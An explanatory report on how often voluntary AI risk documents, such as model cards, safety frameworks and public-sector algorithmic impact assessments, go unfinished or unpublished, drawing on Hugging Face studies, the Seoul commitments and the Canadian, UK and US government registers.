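# Why voluntary AI risk documentation so often goes unfinished or unpublished

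## What are these documents, and when is one finished?

AI risk documentation is a developer's or user's written record of an AI system's risks, tests and limits. It ranges from a one-page summary on a download site to a safety report of several hundred pages. Nearly all of it is self-assessment, in which the organisation that built or bought the system runs the tests, writes the document and decides who can read it. For most of the field's history it has also been voluntary. Researchers proposed formats, and companies signed public commitments at governments' request. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026) now requires the largest developers to publish some of these documents, but much of the rest is still voluntary.

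Companies have promised more documentation of AI risks than they have delivered. Some documents never appear, others come out late or with the section on risks blank, and some stay in a company's files. How often this happens is hard to measure because people disagree about what the documents should contain and when one is finished.

### Five kinds of document

A model card is a short, structured summary of one AI model, such as a language model or an image classifier. The idea comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper by mostly Google researchers that was presented at a conference in January 2019. It proposed that whoever releases a model should also release a record of one or two pages describing it. The proposal was a response to cases such as face-recognition systems that made more errors on darker-skinned women, a flaw discovered only after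 the systems were in use. The template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance (such as a person's age or skin type), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results for each group of people, ethical considerations, and caveats.

Model cards were meant for a wide readership, including software developers choosing a component, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions. In practice the readers are often other developers, who find the cards on platforms such as Hugging Face. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) describe the card as the main way the people who make a model communicate with the people who build on it.

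Mitchell and colleagues let authors tailor the nine sections, accepted that training data might be impossible to disclose, and did not expect companies to reveal proprietary methods. A card with gaps may therefore still follow the template.

A system card is supposed to describe a whole AI system, such as a chatbot or a news feed, including the model, its filters and instructions, its links to other software and the people overseeing it. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, trace the format to Meta, which used it to explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the name has come to mean a much more extensive safety report, released with a new model for business customers, outside researchers and governments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. It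 first covers whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. It then covers safeguards, whether the model behaves as intended and the model's possible welfare, followed by ordinary benchmark scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many of the same topics and also describes how OpenAI secured the model inside the company.

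Names for these documents are inconsistent, so anyone who counts them by title will miscount. Google publishes "model cards" for its Gemini models and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", while the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls a later Anthropic system card a "200+ page model card".

An impact assessment is a structured questionnaire or study of how a system may affect people. The organisation that plans to use the system, such as a ministry, a hospital or a bank, usually writes it. The author works through who could suffer harm, how badly, and what they could do about it, and is meant to finish before the system goes live. The form comes from environmental law. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. One AI version is the European Commission's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which draws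 on more than 50 academic and industrial experts. The organisation's own managers read the assessment first, and whether anyone else sees it varies. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that assessors rely on what the developer has written about a system's limitations and biases. If the developer left that section blank, the assessors have to guess what those limitations and biases are.

A safety framework is a set of rules and not a record of any one model. In it a company sets out how it will test its most capable ("frontier") models and what it will do if one turns out to be dangerous. The readers are governments, the public and the company's own staff. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine recurring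 elements:

- danger thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon
- tests that draw out a model's full abilities
- a schedule for those tests
- protection of the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) against theft
- safeguards on release
- conditions for halting a release
- conditions for halting development
- oversight of whether the company follows its own rules
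- a procedure for updating the framework

By METR's tally, six of the twelve frameworks it examined contain all nine.

An implementation report is the companion document, in which the company records what it did under its framework. Anthropic's Risk Reports of February and August 2026 are examples, and METR has published an outside review of part of the February one.

### What companies promised to publish

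Two sets of voluntary commitments recur in the evidence. One is the White House commitments, which sixteen companies made. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

Under the sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new model within scope. Each report would cover the safety evaluations they had run, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could withhold dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to publish. Under the first commitment, they also agreed that these reports would disclose their procedures for safety and for red-teaming,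 which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

The July 2023 text covers only models more powerful than any then on the market. Read literally, it did not call for a report from a company whose new flagship was slightly behind the leading model. In September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. It never set a number of days or weeks after release by which the report was due.

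The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are firmer in that they set a deadline for a specific document. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model they could not make safe enough.

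The wording on implementation is much softer. Companies promise "public transparency" about how they carry out the commitments, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should share what they cannot publish with trusted parties such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The commitments set no deadline or format, so a company that has never published an implementation report can argue that it has not broken them.

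### Seven places to fail

Follow-through on a commitment to document risks means doing the assessment, finishing the document, publishing it on time and keeping it current. It can fail at any of these stages.

1. The company promises the document. Some developers never do. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap model knocked Nvidia's share price in January 2025, did not sign the Seoul commitments in either round.
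2. Its staff carry out the assessment. They may test too little, or skip the tests, and outsiders see none of it.
3. They complete the document. When METR counted published frameworks in March 2025, it included one from xAI that was still a draft.
4. The company publishes it, and publishes the thing it promised. IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung put out a framework for AI on its own devices. METR counts neither among its twelve.
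5. The document comes out on time. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to accompany the release, because people choose a model on the strength of what they can read about it then. An impact assessment that follows deployment is late by definition.
6. The company keeps it current. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026, and within four weeks it had added appendices on two sibling models and on a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.
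7. The contents are accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview at first contained a quotation from a different Claude model, which the company removed a day later. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took 16 days to notice or fix an executive summary that put alignment risk at "low" where the body of the report had "very low". OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a medical benchmark because it had misconfigured the test.

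Those last errors are public only because both companies keep change logs. A card without one could contain the same slips and look tidier.

Completion is hardest to measure at stage three because there is no common template. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analyzed the documentation for five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards and found 947 different section names, with usage information alone under 97 different labels. To score completeness, the researchers had to build their own template of 8 sections and 23 subsections, and they chose to give safety evaluation 25% of the marks. Different weights would change which cards count as finished.

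*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standardising how developers report tests of language models, warns that completeness measures the reporting, not the rigour of the test. A developer could get a perfect score by filling in every box about a weak evaluation, then present the completed card as proof of safety.

### What a missing document can mean

If a company releases a model and no safety report appears, outsiders can't tell whether the company never ran the tests, ran half of them before moving on to the next launch, or wrote a thorough report that its lawyers withheld. The report may even have been published, since Wang and colleagues found that companies often take documents down or place them several layers deep in their websites.

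Their scoring shows how far this limits the evidence. They turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for what each company had made public by the end of 2024. A company scored one on an indicator if they found adequate evidence from the company itself and zero otherwise, so a company that did the work in private could still score zero. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may well have poor security, but a company worried about theft also has a decent reason not to describe its security publicly. Apart from the sixth commitment, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and the White House set up no mechanism to check on them.

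The ambiguity matters much less when a company promised to publish. If it promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and has not, it broke that promise, whatever it has written internally. Outsiders can't know whether it assessed the risks anyway. They can measure a disclosure rate, the share of promised or due documents that are public, but measuring the share of internal assessments that are completed requires access to the company's internal records.

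### A percentage of what?

Even the disclosure rate is easy to get wrong, because some companies signed after Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at Seoul, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, listed twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Two of those twelve, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the sixteen. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit that was the deadline, that they had just joined, along with the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. Dividing twelve by sixteen to get 75% therefore counts latecomers in the numerator but not in the denominator.

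Matching the names on the lists gives these figures:

| Companies counted | Published a framework | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| The original signatories of May 2024 | 10 of 16 | 62.5% |
| Original signatories with no framework when they signed | 7 of 13 | 54% |
| The four that joined in February 2025 | 2 of 4 | 50% |

The share of signatories that had a framework by that date is 60%. The 54% figure is a closer measure of whether the Seoul promise got companies to do something new, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). If the IBM and Samsung documents count as frameworks, the original group's total rises to 12 of 16, which also gives 75%, but by a different count.

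The same thing happens with model cards, on a far larger scale. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022 and found that 32,111 had a card, or 42.8% (the paper prints 44.2%, which does not match its own counts). Only 17.4% of the cards had a limitations section, which is about 7.5% of all the models. Among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had one. The 7.5% figure describes what developers do, while the 39% is closer to what a typical user sees, because downloads are concentrated in a few models and those with cards accounted for 90.5% of the traffic.

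Liang and colleagues gave both the number of models and the number of cards, so a reader can redo the calculation. Studies that start from published documents often do not allow this, and they make the field look better than it is because they leave out whoever published nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) carefully grades twelve companies' frameworks and gives them all low marks, but it gives no mark to a company that signed at Seoul and never wrote a framework. If the eight signatories missing from METR's list were counted as zeros, the median for all twenty would fall between the second-lowest and third-lowest marks in the study.

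## How much of a model card do developers fill in?

Most of the evidence on model cards comes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Anyone can upload a model there, and the model's page displays whatever card the uploader wrote. The site offers a template, but its sections are optional and nobody reviews the finished card. Since the pages are public, researchers can collect thousands of them and count what developers left out.

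The 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues found there in October 2022 came from 6,392 accounts. To see what was in them, the researchers used software that looked for keywords in each card's headings and text, and sorted the contents into seven standard sections. If a card mentioned CO2, for instance, it counted as having an environmental impact section. These are the fill rates for the most common section and the four rarest:

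| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Across all cards, developers filled in the remaining two sections, on a model's uses and on how to get started, more often than the limitations section but less often than the training section. So most developers described how they built the model, but few described how well it works or where it fails.

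Even these figures overstate how complete model cards are, because a section counted as filled if it contained any relevant text. When Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic, they found test results such as accuracy scores in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections. Of the limitations sections, 27.2% mentioned a weakness of the model and 30.1% a weakness of its training data. The sorting was automatic and probably missed some examples. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use the model in production.

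Software wrote most of the environmental sections. Of the 639, 542 matched boilerplate from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and draft part of its card. A person apparently chose to report emissions on the other 97 cards, or 0.3% of all the cards examined.

The gaps were also growing. After adjusting for model type, Liang and colleagues found that the share of cards with a training section was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section was falling by almost 0.3 points. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks at the time, so newcomers may explain much of the change.

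Datasets on Hugging Face have cards too. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, looked at all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty, which left 7,433 to study. The suggested template has five sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for using the data, and additional information. A card counted as complete if their software found all five headings, word for word, with something written under each. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% were complete, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

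That gradient is much steeper than the one for model cards, perhaps partly because of the method. Exact matching fails a card that gives the same information under different headings, so it favors people who follow the template. A complete card can also give far more space to some sections than to others. In the top 100, the section on considerations for use, where biases, limitations and social impact belong, made up 2.1% of the text, while the description took up 36.2%.

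### Headings with nothing under them

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, examined 700,072 open projects on Hugging Face in June 2024. They excluded unfinished projects and file dumps, which left 456,545 that someone could use, for instance because the page had working instructions or the model ran with the site's own tools. Of these, 15.9% documented an evaluation, 2.2% documented risks and limitations, 0.7% reported carbon emissions, and about 0.1% did all three.

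The 2.2% figure depends heavily on how Chakraborti and colleagues treated blanks. A risk heading appeared on 21.6% of the usable projects, but they excluded unfilled and auto-generated sections, which removed about nine in ten of those headings. Some software creates a card from the template automatically, and many developers never replace the "More information needed" under the heading.

The second team also counted projects with no card at all as failures, so their 2.2% is more comparable to the 7.5% of all models that had a limitations section in 2022 than to the 17.4% of cards that did. The drop could mean that developers got worse, or just that the second team was stricter.

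Chakraborti and colleagues then asked whether developers who report tests of their models also write about the risks. They analyzed 7,093 models whose size and training data were public (the paper's abstract gives 7,903, apparently with two digits swapped). In this unusually open group, 23.2% documented an evaluation and 7.9% documented risks. After adjusting for factors such as model size, popularity and team size, they found that models with a documented evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also documenting risks. They describe this as "149.2% more likely", but the figure refers to odds, not probability. At this group's overall rate, that means roughly 14% of models with a documented evaluation also documented risks, compared with 6% of those without.

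The researchers don't claim that testing a model makes a developer think about its risks, and a conscientious developer would do both anyway. Their second result points the other way. Every model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, has been through the same tests. Among 789 of those models, the odds of documenting risks fell by 53.4% for each standard deviation of extra accuracy. Only about 9% of leaderboard models documented risks, so this estimate probably rests on around 70 cards and could easily be inaccurate. Still, it suggests that a good test score doesn't prompt a developer to disclose much else.

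Chakraborti and colleagues found that models trained on medical, legal or financial data were no more likely than other models to have documented risks, even though mistakes in these fields can have serious consequences.

### Has it improved since?

Two studies from 2025 looked at far fewer cards in more depth. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ten cards with 43 ethical requirements, which they compiled from published guidelines, documentation templates and the cards themselves. Earlier researchers had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. Together, the five praised cards addressed 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending cards together addressed 11.

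This looks bad, but the original model card template covers only 20 of the 43 items, so even a developer who completed it perfectly would miss more than half. Comparing the two groups is more useful. Four of the five praised cards included some assessment of risks, and four advised users on how to reduce them. Only two of the five trending cards assessed risks, and none gave that advice. All ten cards described the quality of the training or evaluation, but none explained how users could interpret the model's predictions.

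*AI Transparency Atlas* reports much higher figures. More than 90% of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined included evaluation metrics, roughly 65% had something on safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias or uses to avoid. This would be a large improvement on 2022, when 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section.

The higher Atlas figure probably isn't a sign of improvement since 2022. The 2022 count included every card on the site, even those of hobbyists who uploaded a single experiment. The Atlas researchers picked 100 cards to cover a range of model types and sizes, and a hand-picked set can easily lean towards better-known models. The 100 most downloaded models were already at 47% in 2022. The researchers also graded depth, and found that the safety material was often no more than a passing mention.

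The second half of the *AI Transparency Atlas* study covers 50 models, including commercial ones that are not on Hugging Face. For each item in the researchers' template, a program searched the web and passed the results to three language models. Each of the three labelled the item as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label set the score. A few large companies scored around 80%, while most providers scored under 60%.

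Providers lost the most points on safety testing. Each item was worth 4 points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. Providers lost 148 points (74%) on deceptive behaviour, 124 (62%) on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 (58%) on child safety.

There are good reasons not to rely on these scores. The researchers report no comparison with human graders, so the error rate of the three language models is unknown. The whole exercise cost less than $3, so they could have afforded to check a sample of models against human graders. Taking a majority vote helps when graders make different mistakes, but all three read the same search results. If the search missed a document, all three would mark the item absent and the provider would lose points. Less well-known companies whose documents are hard to find would lose the most, which could explain some of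 the gap between large and small providers. The template also has 23 items according to the text but 36 in the table of scores.

Two larger counts from 2026 avoid the problem of hand-picked samples. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, covered the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool that copies information from a model's page into a standard inventory, with a slot for each kind of information. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded models for safety-related terms. Depending on whose count one uses, the share of developers who document limits or risks is anywhere from 2% to 75%:

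| Count | Covers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, October 2022 | 32,111 cards | Keywords for limitations, in headings or text | 17.4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, June 2024 | 456,545 usable projects | A risk section that the developer had filled in | 2.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues, 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | A limitations entry that the tool could extract | 16.7% |
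| Chae and colleagues, January 2026 | 500 most downloaded models | Safety-related content, by keyword | 75.2% |

Most of this spread comes from differences in the samples and in how strict the rules are. The 75.2% figure comes from the most popular models and the loosest rule. Chae and colleagues complain that many of these safety sections warn broadly that a model may produce harmful content but don't describe what the developer tested or how the model failed.

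The 2022 and 2026 figures, 17.4% and 16.7%, are the closest we have to a before-and-after comparison. Erfan and colleagues left out the least downloaded models, which should have raised their figure, but it was still slightly lower. This doesn't prove stagnation, because their tool clearly misses some content. It found no statements of intended use or performance metrics on any of the 97,940 pages, which can't be right, because other researchers have found many cards with both. It may have missed limitations sections too. It did find safety risk assessments for 9.8% of the models and energy consumption for 19 models.

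### Does a better card bring more downloads?

In every large count across the site, popular models have fuller cards. The most recent, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used 66,909 models from February 2026 to compare the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the top group and 234 in the bottom group.

The two groups overlap a lot, though. If you picked one card at random from each, the popular model's card would be longer about 65% of the time. The true gap is probably wider, because Wu and colleagues first dropped every model with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of the models remaining at that stage. They measured length, links and code examples, but did not count sections on risk. When they read 18 popular cards by hand, 12 had something about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

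If fuller cards attract users, developers have a selfish reason to write them. Liang and colleagues tested this. They chose 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, all with no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the paper's authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team posted 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they left 92 similar models from the same pool unchanged.

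They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in downloads for models that did not get a card from the change for models that did. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a quiet week on the site.

In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. The first batch was larger and showed no sign of an effect, since downloads rose by 2.2% and the comparison group rose by 2.4%. Averaged over all 42 models, the rise is about 12% before subtracting any change in the comparison group, and nearly all of it comes from the 16 models in the second batch.

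Liang and colleagues' suggestion that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch doesn't hold up well. The holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both postings, and the comparison models' downloads covered the same holiday. A more ordinary explanation is that downloads are erratic, and with 16 models, a couple with unusually high counts can move the average a long way.

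Even if the 29% is real, it is weak evidence about the effect of documenting risks. The new cards added everything at once, including instructions for running the model, and a working code example seems more likely to attract users than a paragraph on bias. Nobody has compared two groups of models given the same card with and without the section on risks. Liang and colleagues' experiment also covered only models that were already popular and followed them for only three weeks, and they call for larger trials.

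### Used because documented, or documented because used?

Without a convincing experiment, the link between popularity and documentation has several possible explanations. Popularity could come first, since a developer whose model becomes popular gets questions from users and has a reason to answer them on the card. Something similar may have happened with datasets. The Hugging Face template includes a line thanking the person who added the dataset to the site, which suggests that volunteers wrote cards for some datasets because they were already well known.

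It's also possible that neither causes the other. A new model from Google or Meta will attract downloads because of the company's name, and those companies have people who can write a long card. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for a developer's reputation, so their comparison can't separate the effect of reputation on downloads from the effect of a good card.

The results of Chae and colleagues support this last explanation, at least for the most popular models. Within their top 500, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms a card contained. The developer mattered far more. Cards from Meta and Google had many such terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Yet Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500, so thin safety documentation hasn't stopped people from using them. But because all 500 models are very popular, their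 cards could still differ from those on the rest of the site in how much they say about safety.

Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people read a card. Wu and colleagues point out that the count includes automated requests, so a program that fetches a model every time it starts raises the count without anyone looking at the page. Their results barely changed when they removed the 1% most downloaded models, so a few extreme cases don't explain the pattern. Models with more likes, which require a person to click a button, also had longer cards.

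The popularity gradient makes the low averages look less bad. Chakraborti and colleagues found that only 5.5% of usable projects had been built into an app on Hugging Face, so a large share of the blank cards belong to models that hardly anyone relies on. Hugging Face keeps each card's edit history, so researchers could check whether developers of popular models add a limitations section before or after downloads climb, but none of these studies included that check.

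## How often are AI impact assessments completed and made public?

An impact assessment usually stays in the files of the ministry, agency or company that wrote it, unlike the model cards on Hugging Face. To calculate a completion rate, outsiders would also need to know how many systems should have been assessed, and hardly any organisations publish that number.

The best evidence comes from governments that require their own departments to document their use of AI. Canada requires a scored questionnaire, the UK requires a public record for each tool, and US agencies must list their uses of AI and assess the riskiest ones.

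### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment if they want to use software to make or support decisions about people, such as who qualifies for a benefit. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the form has 65 questions on risk and 41 on what the department is doing to reduce it.

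The team starts with basic facts about the project, including the name of the senior official responsible and the reasons for automating. It then answers questions about the system, the algorithm, the decision, the possible effects on people, and the data. Many of the answers carry points:

| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: project | 10 | 22 |
| Risk: system | 9 | 17 |
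| Risk: algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Risk: decision | 1 | 8 |
| Risk: effects on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Risk: data | 16 | 55 |
| Mitigation: consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Mitigation: safeguards | 37 | 67 |

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is a completed 20-page form for a machine-learning model that sorts employment insurance files. The department wanted to reduce a backlog of recalculations by having staff look first at the cases that matter most to claimants. It expected the model to be "very effective", an answer that added no points to the assessment's score. Asked how it would keep the system to its stated purpose, the department began by stressing strict adherence to the Treasury Board's guidelines, a promise that gives a reader little information about the safeguard itself.

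When the form is complete, the team adds up the risk points, out of 169. If the team has at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80%), it reduces the risk score by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact).

A system with 90 risk points would have 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, or high impact. With 62 mitigation points, its score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, and it would drop to Level II, but with 61 it would stay at Level III. The level determines what kind of peer review the system needs and how closely people must be involved in its decisions, so a team just above a boundary has a good reason to look for one more mitigation point.

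The Secretariat tells a team to choose the lowest-scoring option for any question it can't answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, a team that never looked into a possible problem could get a lower risk score than a team that looked and found one.

The department must complete the form at the start of the design phase, and again just before the system goes live to check that the answers match what it built. It must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, and its privacy officials should review the form before publication. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the department to release the final results before putting the system into production, and to update them on a schedule. Since only the second version has to be public, readers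 can't necessarily see whether the score changed between the two.

Departments were slow to submit assessments at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that they had submitted only one, which came from the Treasury Board itself. Canada's immigration department had published seven by December 2023, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* put the total for the whole government at 22 in August 2024.

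The completion rate can't be calculated from public information because there is no public total of the systems that should have an assessment. Twenty-two assessments seems low for a national government, but some systems can legally go without one. The 2021 text of the Government of Canada's directive exempted national security systems and anything that a department had developed or bought before April 2020.

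### Britain's register, before and after the mandate

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to tell the public how and why they use an algorithmic tool. Although these records are not impact assessments, they are useful evidence because anyone can count them and the standard was voluntary before the government made it compulsory.

The government published the standard in November 2021. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. Computer Weekly reported that the register held just seven records in March 2024.

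Public bodies rated their own compliance higher. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of the 32 that had deployed AI, four said their AI always complied with the standard, four said usually, 11 sometimes, one rarely and 12 never.

Nineteen bodies said they complied at least some of the time, but a few months later seven records had been published for the entire public sector. Some of the 19 may have had only tools that the standard doesn't cover, or may have filled in the template without publishing it. Even so, the mismatch is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask organisations whether they follow the rules.

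The government announced in February 2024 that the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard would become mandatory for central departments. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes the phased rollout, which began in March 2024. Each organisation had to list its algorithmic tools, decide which were in scope, and complete and publish a record for each of those.

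By January 2025 the register had 33 records, and PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) reported that only 18 of them came from central government. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), MPs on the Committee of Public Accounts concluded that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk, and they asked the technology department to report back on compliance within six months. Officials agreed that there should be more records and said the pace was picking up.

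The register gained 26 records in the ten months to January 2025 and another 26 by early May, for a total of 59. Pressure from the committee, which questioned officials on 30 January, may have sped up publication, but some of the later records were probably already being prepared.

In June 2025 the government set a target of publishing a record by the end of the year for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March 2025, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025). The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that departments did this in December. By April 2026 the register had 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. *Document type*, an undated page of GOV.UK's technical documentation, gives the number as 155.

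The register therefore gained about one record every four months while the standard was voluntary, and almost five a month in the two years after that. The number of AI tools in government was also growing, and some of the new records came from local councils and devolved governments that the mandate doesn't cover. But the increase is so large that much of it is very likely due to the mandate and the central team that helped departments comply.

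Meeting the 2025 target meant a completion rate of 100% for one list of tools, but departments drew up that list themselves, and it stopped at March 2025. The target also left out arm's-length bodies, the agencies and regulators that run many public services at one remove from ministers. The Government Digital Service describes the result as a "full picture" of how central government services use algorithms. That is hard to accept, because two months later a technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in operation. Without that count, the government can't show how many tools have no record.

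Murray's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), also explains that the mandate is a policy, not a law, and is enforced mainly through funding. Before a team can receive funds for an in-scope tool, it must commit to publishing a record. This gives officials some power over new projects, though a team could still take the money and fail to publish. The check also applies only to spending above certain thresholds, so a cheap tool can escape it.

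### US agencies and their riskiest systems

US federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory, 69% more than the year before. Some of the growth came from fuller reporting. For example, NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community.

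Agencies labelled 445 of the uses, or 12.3%, as "high-impact". The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directed agencies to follow minimum practices for these uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, and monitoring for harm afterwards. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

The CIO Council's *AI in Action* gives the closest figure to a government-wide completion rate. It reported that by 16 December 2024, in the Biden administration's final weeks, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the AI uses that could affect people's rights or safety. For 2025, however, Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses, the equivalent category by then, lacked at least some of the required risk information.

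These figures are compatible because they measure different things. An agency could finish an impact assessment but leave the field on appeals blank, and Brookings would count the entry as incomplete. The 80% figure covers only whether the assessment existed, and it relies on agencies' own reports. Outsiders can't check those reports because the inventory doesn't include the assessments. FedScoop found that the Labor Department, for example, keeps its completed forms in a "secure repository".

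Some agencies also appear to have done little. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that the FBI had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses. Other parts of the Justice Department gave a similar account and said the work was under way.

In other cases it's unclear whether an agency stopped doing the work or stopped describing it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's policies on AI in government, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had explained in 2024 how it was protecting veterans from inappropriate uses of AI. The 2025 inventory had less detail. She accepted that the department might be taking the same care as before, but said she now had much less confidence in it.

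When the April 2026 deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. It reported that several, including the Labor Department, NASA and the State Department, had met the requirements. Others were still working on them, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline completely. Some agencies had reclassified systems so that the requirements no longer applied.

Reclassifying is easier than it used to be. Under the Biden rules, a system needed safeguards if it controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Under the current rules, it has to be the "principal basis" for one. An agency can argue that a system which flags people for investigation isn't the principal basis for anything, because an officer makes the final decision. Friedler argues that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. (Employers in New York City have a similar kind of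 latitude under the city's law on audits of hiring tools.)

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Agencies cited the "principal basis" test for more than half of the downgrades. Eight other uses gained the label in 2025.

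The 2025 inventory also has a new category for uses that an agency would normally presume to be high-impact but decided were not. It contains 110 entries. Together with the 445 uses classed as high-impact, that makes 555 candidates, of which agencies exempted about one in five. Each agency makes this decision itself, although it would also have to do the extra work if it classed the use as high-impact. Some of the decisions may well be right. NASA said that it looked closely at three possible high-impact uses and found that they didn't meet the criteria, and that it had done an impact assessment for every use in its inventory anyway.

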